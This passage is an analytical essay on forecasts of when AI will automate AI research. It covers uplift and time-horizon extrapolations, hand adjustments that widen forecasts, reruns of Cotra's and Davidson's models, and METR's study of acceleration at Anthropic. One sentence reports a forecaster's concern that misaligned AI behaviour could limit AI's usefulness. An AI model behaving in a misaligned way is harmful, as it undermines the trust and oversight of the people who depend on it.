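E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly more compute automates the rest. Kwa put f at 25–50% in January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together, these increase effective compute by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The table starts f at 37.5% and shows when it would reach 99% if effective compute kept growing at that pace.

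| Value of 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Wait from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fast automation) | 3.3 OOMs | 3.0 years |
| 2.85 (middle of Kwa's range) | 6.3 OOMs | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 (slow automation) | 9.3 OOMs | 8.4 years |

The middle row gives a date in late 2031, and the median of Kwa's full simulations is in 2032. The full model adds AI's contribution to research, but it also includes research getting harder over time and computing power growing more slowly after 2029. These changes apparently nearly cancel out, so feedback mostly keeps progress near its present pace.

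Kwa made several assumptions that lean towards later dates, including that AI approaches full automation of research without ever reaching it, and that fast work on automated tasks can't make up for slow work on the others. Even with strongly diminishing returns, the date moves only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

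In Kwa's model, chips and staff follow one preset path, so none of the simulations include a collapse in investment. This omission matters for the right tail, which represents long timelines. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The narrow spread of dates is conditional on continued growth and doesn't measure how likely that growth is.

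### Extrapolating uplift

Time horizons are also increasingly expensive to measure, because METR has to pay people to complete ever-longer tasks. The AI Futures Project still treated the trend as its best single piece of evidence in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Mainly for these reasons, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Faster measured progress had reversed part of the delay that better modelling had added to the forecasts.

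By August 2026 the group could set the requirement from time horizons, revenue, or the uplift that AI gives to coding. Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight, because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

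1. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings.
3. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates used | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | spring 2030 |
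| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of ten months | early 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 required | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters little, as Lifland and colleagues intended. The other two estimates matter more, but the evidence for them is poor. The lowest figure for present uplift, 1.04, comes from a METR study that found a range of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The highest figure, 4, comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

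The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months for uplift minus one, or 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually capable new model. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the doubling time is still right if they always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor. However, the first survey figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the measured growth could come from comparing different groups and different averages. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

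A reader of the August update objected that a large speed-up doesn't prove that AI can work without people. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the rest, the work is finished 20 times as fast, but AI alone might finish nothing. To count as an Automated Coder, AI alone must be worth more than people alone. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the automated share of coding tasks eventually reaches 100%. That is probably right in the long run, but if the last few tasks are unusually hard, the speed-up could pass 20 times well before there is an Automated Coder.

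The full model also uses uplift somewhat differently. It calculates from today's uplift and its growth rate how the automated share of coding rises with effective compute, then finds the level of effective compute at which AI can replace the coders. The other two methods find that level by extending the horizon or revenue trend.

The revenue forecast links the leading AI company's annual sales to Epoch AI's index of general ability. Sales have grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected sales growth to slow, so they assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

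### Three methods with much in common

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since a horizon measured on test tasks could easily have given a different decade from sales figures. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute required, and all use the same projections of chips, staff and automated research to estimate when a company reaches it. If a shortage of electricity stops the growth of data centres in 2028, all three dates will be too early.

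The trends also share causes. A more capable coding model lengthens time horizons, speeds up engineers and attracts customers, so one burst of progress raises all three trends. If the burst is temporary, a forecaster who extrapolates them will overestimate future progress on all three.

The same person also chooses the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose values before looking at the results. Lifland, however, saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

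Forecasters still disagree even though different methods give similar results. In a forum discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, one commenter noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions had not converged as the dates approached, which Lifland found somewhat concerning. The results of Kokotajlo's methods seem to differ less from one another than his forecasts differ from Lifland's, which suggests that personal judgement affects all of the methods.

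A fourth calculation has the same weakness. The group estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This tests the scenario against events, but the estimate of how much progress remains still comes from the scenario, which the same group wrote.

### Widening a forecast by hand

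These forecasters all adjust their models' output for factors the models leave out, and the adjustments account for much of the width of the final forecasts.

In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Experience with the AI 2027 model supported this adjustment, because Lifland had also chosen a later date than that model's simulations gave, and the later date soon looked better. Kokotajlo kept the median unchanged and widened the forecast in both directions. His adjusted forecast gave a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no general AI in 2050.

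Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August 2026, thought the model was too confident. The model's probability of an Automated Coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the probability of arrival after January 2035. One of his concerns was that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might limit AI's usefulness even as its technical skill kept improving.

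A forecaster can make an adjustment of this size without being extremely pessimistic. Suppose they give a 25% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 50% chance of arrival after 2035 if it is. If the model's estimate is 10%, the combined probability is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Of those 20 percentage points, 12.5 come from the possibility that the model is wrong, so running more simulations would not make the estimate more reliable.

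The three adjusted forecasts from August 2026 have very different widths, though they come from the same model:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10–90 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

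The forecast ranges begin five months apart but end 40 years apart. An endogenous model can therefore support a narrow or a very wide forecast, depending on its inputs and how much the forecaster trusts it.

Hand adjustments can also shorten a forecast's tail. Because the AI Futures Model leaves out automated chip research and AI's effect on the wider economy, Lifland in December 2025 raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. Halstead put a random upper limit on the length of each simulated takeoff and made some very short takeoffs last at least six months. These adjustments are rough substitutes for the feedback loops and delays that Davidson and Epoch AI tried to model directly.

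The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project had previously been unclear about this, so some of its older forecasts may not be strictly comparable. A forecast of actual dates has to allow for a slowdown, so it needs a longer right tail. Suppose the chance of arrival after 2035 is 20% without a slowdown, and governments or companies have a 25% chance of delaying AI past 2035 if it would otherwise arrive by then. The total chance of arrival after 2035 is then 40%, but the increase would not be evidence that the technical forecast was too early.

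### The case for broad distributions

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, drawing on different fields and kinds of evidence that no one person can fully assess. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of these people are wrong.

In the three August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave slightly more than a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2030, Halstead gave 40%, and Lifland gave 50%. Weighting them equally gives about 33%, three times Kokotajlo's figure. Adding forecasters from outside the group would probably lengthen the tail further.

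According to the essay, people known for predicting early dates also often have broad forecasts. It describes an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% during later terms. Quoting only the median would leave out the chance of arrival within a year and the chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

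The essay gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of three years to a century. It puts about a one-in-five chance on arrival within the next five years. A broad forecast is therefore no reason to delay preparing, and Forethought recommends plans that cover early arrival without abandoning projects that take a decade to produce results.

Disagreement alone can't determine how broad a forecast should be. Some forecasts differ because they concern different milestones. The essay predicts dramatic changes to civilisation, whereas an Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers at one company. Old forecasts also deserve less weight when newer measurements have superseded their assumptions, and the AI Futures Project moved its own dates earlier in its first update of 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. Neither reason applies to the gap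 between Lifland's 2070 and Kokotajlo's 2030, because they forecast the same milestone in the same month with the same model.

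## Forecasts against events since 2020

Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2052, and Davidson's for full automation was 2043. Both dates now look late, mainly because Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow far more slowly than it did. Missing feedback is not the main reason, since Davidson's model includes feedback and his date still looks late.

### What Cotra and Davidson expected

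In 2026 Astral Codex Ten compared the growth the two forecasters had assumed with Epoch AI's data. The comparison relies on work by John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Effective compute, in OOMs | 0.56 | 1.03 |

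The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed progress in algorithms. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices. The rest probably comes mostly from longer training runs, which neither modelled.

The medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23, so effective compute had to grow by 11.5 OOMs. That takes about 21 years at the assumed pace and 11 years at the actual pace, so the correction alone would have moved a simple extrapolation from 2041 to 2031. Neither calculation includes any help from AI.

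Faster growth rates alone would not have fixed Bio Anchors itself, because Cotra also set ceilings. She allowed better algorithms to cut this anchor's requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. Threefold annual progress for six years gives a factor of 729, so by 2026 algorithms had nearly reached that limit. Once they reach it, the requirement stops falling at 3 × 10^31 FLOP. With Cotra's hardware prices and her cap on spending, nobody can afford that much before about 2043, however quickly budgets reach the cap. Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look prescient therefore holds for a simple extrapolation, but not for Cotra's model, which would also have needed higher ceilings.

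Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on image-recognition results, which implied gains of about 1.7-fold a year, but she lowered the figure to about 1.3-fold. That adjustment accounts for just under a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the choice of image recognition accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition, while the leading AI systems could still be improved a lot. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

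The threefold figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the rate is 1.5-fold, Cotra's assumption was nearly right, and the date in the example moves from 2031 to 2036. Her forecast would still have been too late, but by half as much.

#### Two corrections

The training requirement is harder to check than the growth rates, since nobody has yet trained a transformative system. In one argument, Cotra estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 2.5 OOMs behind the brain, give or take one, by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years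 earlier or later, so they reveal little about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. Twenty years of algorithmic progress is worth 2.3 OOMs at the rate Cotra assumed, but 9.5 OOMs at Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year. If Epoch AI's rate is right, the requirement depends heavily on which year's algorithms it refers to.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier argued that Bio Anchors was overconfident because it fixed the trends in hardware prices and algorithms. The forecast put too little probability on early dates, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median.

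If Cotra had instead treated growth in effective compute as equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs a year, the 10–90 interval for covering 11.5 OOMs would have run from 2031 to 2044, even with the requirement known exactly. A wider forecast would have been better here because it would have given more probability to early dates.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

Crox estimated that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's interactive model, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. The table shows when the model reaches full automation with each of Crox's two changes.

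| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox derived the lower requirement from the AI of late 2024. The best systems then had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and he judged that companies could use them to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's schedule puts full automation about 5.3 orders of magnitude above that level, so the requirement falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

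The 2.5% is a guess, within a range of 1% to 10%, but the date isn't very sensitive to it. Starting from 1% raises the requirement to 10^33 FLOP, which adds about eight months at the new pace. The date depends more on the distance left to full automation. Crox's conservative scenario assumes eight orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation instead of six, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP.

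After allowing for a slowdown in spending and hiring, he settled on an average date of 2030, with 2026 in an aggressive scenario and 2035 in a conservative one. Astral Codex Ten credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but with those figures alone, the model still gives late 2034. The guess about what AI could already do has a larger effect on the date.

Neither change strengthens the feedback. Crox left the returns to software research at 1.25 and assumed that research input grows 2.4-fold a year, which gives 2.4^1.25, or threefold progress a year. To get the same progress from Davidson's 20% growth in research labour, he would have needed returns of about 6, which would have made automated research explosive. Crox's choice is the sensible one because companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly. The ten-year shift therefore came from inputs, and a forecaster whose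 model had no feedback could have made much the same correction.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the aggressive scenario has not come true. In the central scenario, AI could do more than 20% of research tasks by now but would hardly change the pace of progress until 2028. Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI began to affect that pace sooner.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa points out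 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, and dated each one from when most employees could use it.

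| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about the spread of task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Unreleased models made a difference too. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

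The lower figure for all developers matters because a forecast of when *anyone* builds advanced AI depends on the whole frontier. According to METR, it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, most of the METR team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, within the range of 1.3 to 3.

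#### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The other evidence on causes is mostly testimony. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave the polls little weight. Its figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

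METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and earlier outside evidence fits this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without any feedback.

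Before METR's study, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to explain the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Only one of 18 Anthropic researchers surveyed thought this model could already replace an entry-level colleague. The 80% figure therefore applies to the pace in October 2026, and it would be a mistake to credit AI with that share of the whole year's gains.

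#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details about bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its understanding changed several times as new information arrived.

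Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Even if this is true, forecasters have to rely on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

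Public information may lag behind events. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

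### From a doubled pace to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise their forecasts. They estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The next table shows the same calculation for other values within METR's uncertainty.

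| Overall speed-up | AI's part if it caused half | AI's part if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.74 times |
| 3 times | 1.73 times | 2.41 times |

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If physical compute keeps growing by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, algorithms must provide all the extra speed, so they have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as before. If research effort grows only with the square root of labour, because experiments still need chips, the staff must be about six times as productive. The 12-fold figure from the polls therefore looks exaggerated, though perhaps not absurdly so.

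The estimate was surprisingly high given the group's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. The group then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
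| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

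Their last method, filtering, keeps only the simulated histories in which AI multiplies progress by 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September. The growth rate matters as much as the level. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because most of the surviving runs had been growing even faster than that. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 means AI's extra contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept growing by the same factor every six months, AI would be multiplying progress by nearly 10 in November 2027. If the speed-up in May was really 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 3. A forecast of short timelines therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how little AI was helping six months earlier.

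Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if AI's true contribution were this large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. A forecaster who starts from the model's 4% should end up at only 25%, while someone who distrusts the model and starts from 30% should end up at 77%. Lifland and colleagues had reason to distrust their model, since simpler calculations that don't use the model also gave dates in 2027 and 2028. But several of those calculations rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they aren't fully independent of METR's study.

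#### What happens to the width

The dates in the table are less than a year and a half apart, which shows how closely the methods agree, not how uncertain the forecast is. A 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it does so later or never, and "later" could mean 2029 or 2070.

METR's estimate removes one source of late dates, the possibility that AI gives researchers little help. But AI could still help a lot in 2026 and progress could then stall for lack of chips, data or money. Suppose a forecast gives late dates a 30% probability, with 20 points from AI giving little help and 10 from a later stall. If the new evidence completely rules out the first, the probability of late dates falls to 10/80, or 12.5%. The median's move to next year doesn't by itself justify cutting that probability to zero.

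The revision also tests the August forecasts. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027. Three months later, the group expected a harder milestone to arrive in 2027. His 43-year interval was barely wide enough on the early side, although it had seemed to extend excessively late.

### Sixteen-minute tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts confuse performance on benchmarks with performance in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research. After he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores imply tasks of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

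Part of this gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a field well may be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour task on METR's scale could then take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. The remaining factor of more than three probably arises because real work involves vague goals, unfamiliar systems and results that nobody can check automatically.

If the growth rate were right, a 33-fold gap in level would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the workplace horizon is also growing much more slowly. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings, which is about three years at four months each but more than nine at a year each. On the slower path, AI would not reliably do a month of real research until about 2036.

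That path is only an illustration, and a few months of data from OpenAI are a weak basis for a trend. People also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which can hold down the measured success rate.

Both Naam and METR could be right about the present. According to METR's interviews, AI works mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that reliably saves a researcher 16 minutes at a time, hundreds of times a day, could greatly speed up research. Naam's data are much harder to reconcile with the forecast of 2027, which requires AI that can replace researchers, because they give little sign that such AI is a year away. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

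Naam is less persuasive about what caused the acceleration, which is still an open question. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending also goes to staff and experiments. If inputs explain most of the rise, AI's contribution is closer to 1.4 than 1.7, and progress will slow when spending growth slows.

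Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is the more demanding milestone, so comparing medians overstates the disagreement between the two sides. They differ largely on how much probability to assign to the 2030s and 2040s.

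### Why the right tail is still untested

Two forecasters can agree about everything that happened up to 2026 and still make very different forecasts for 2050. Suppose both expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year until 2029, but one expects that growth to continue afterwards and the other expects it to stall for lack of electricity. No observation so far favours either forecast, because both predict the same growth until 2029.

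Faster growth also brings the possible stall closer. Crox listed energy as the first serious limit on training, at about 10^29 physical FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25 in 2023. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run will reach that limit around 2029. METR's reassurance about bottlenecks covers only the next 12 months.

The next table shows the effect of a slowdown in growth after 2030. Both columns start from 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The first uses the old assumption of 0.56 OOMs a year throughout. The second uses the actual rate of 1.03 OOMs a year until 2030 and a hypothetical 0.3 after that.

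| Training requirement (FLOP) | Slow, steady growth | Fast growth until 2030, then slow |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2039 |
| 10^39 | 2049 | 2049 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the earliest date forward by eight years but does not change the latest, so the spread widens from 11 years to 19. A forecaster who learns that inputs have been growing quickly should therefore make the early dates much earlier, but should move the late ones only if there is some reason to think the growth will last or that AI will be able to sustain it.

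The next few years will provide only limited evidence about which forecasters have the better model. Suppose one gives a 60% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2029 and another gives 20%. The odds that the first has the better model triple if it happens and halve if it doesn't. Someone who had trusted both equally should therefore still give the first a one-in-three chance of having the better model if 2029 arrives without such an AI.
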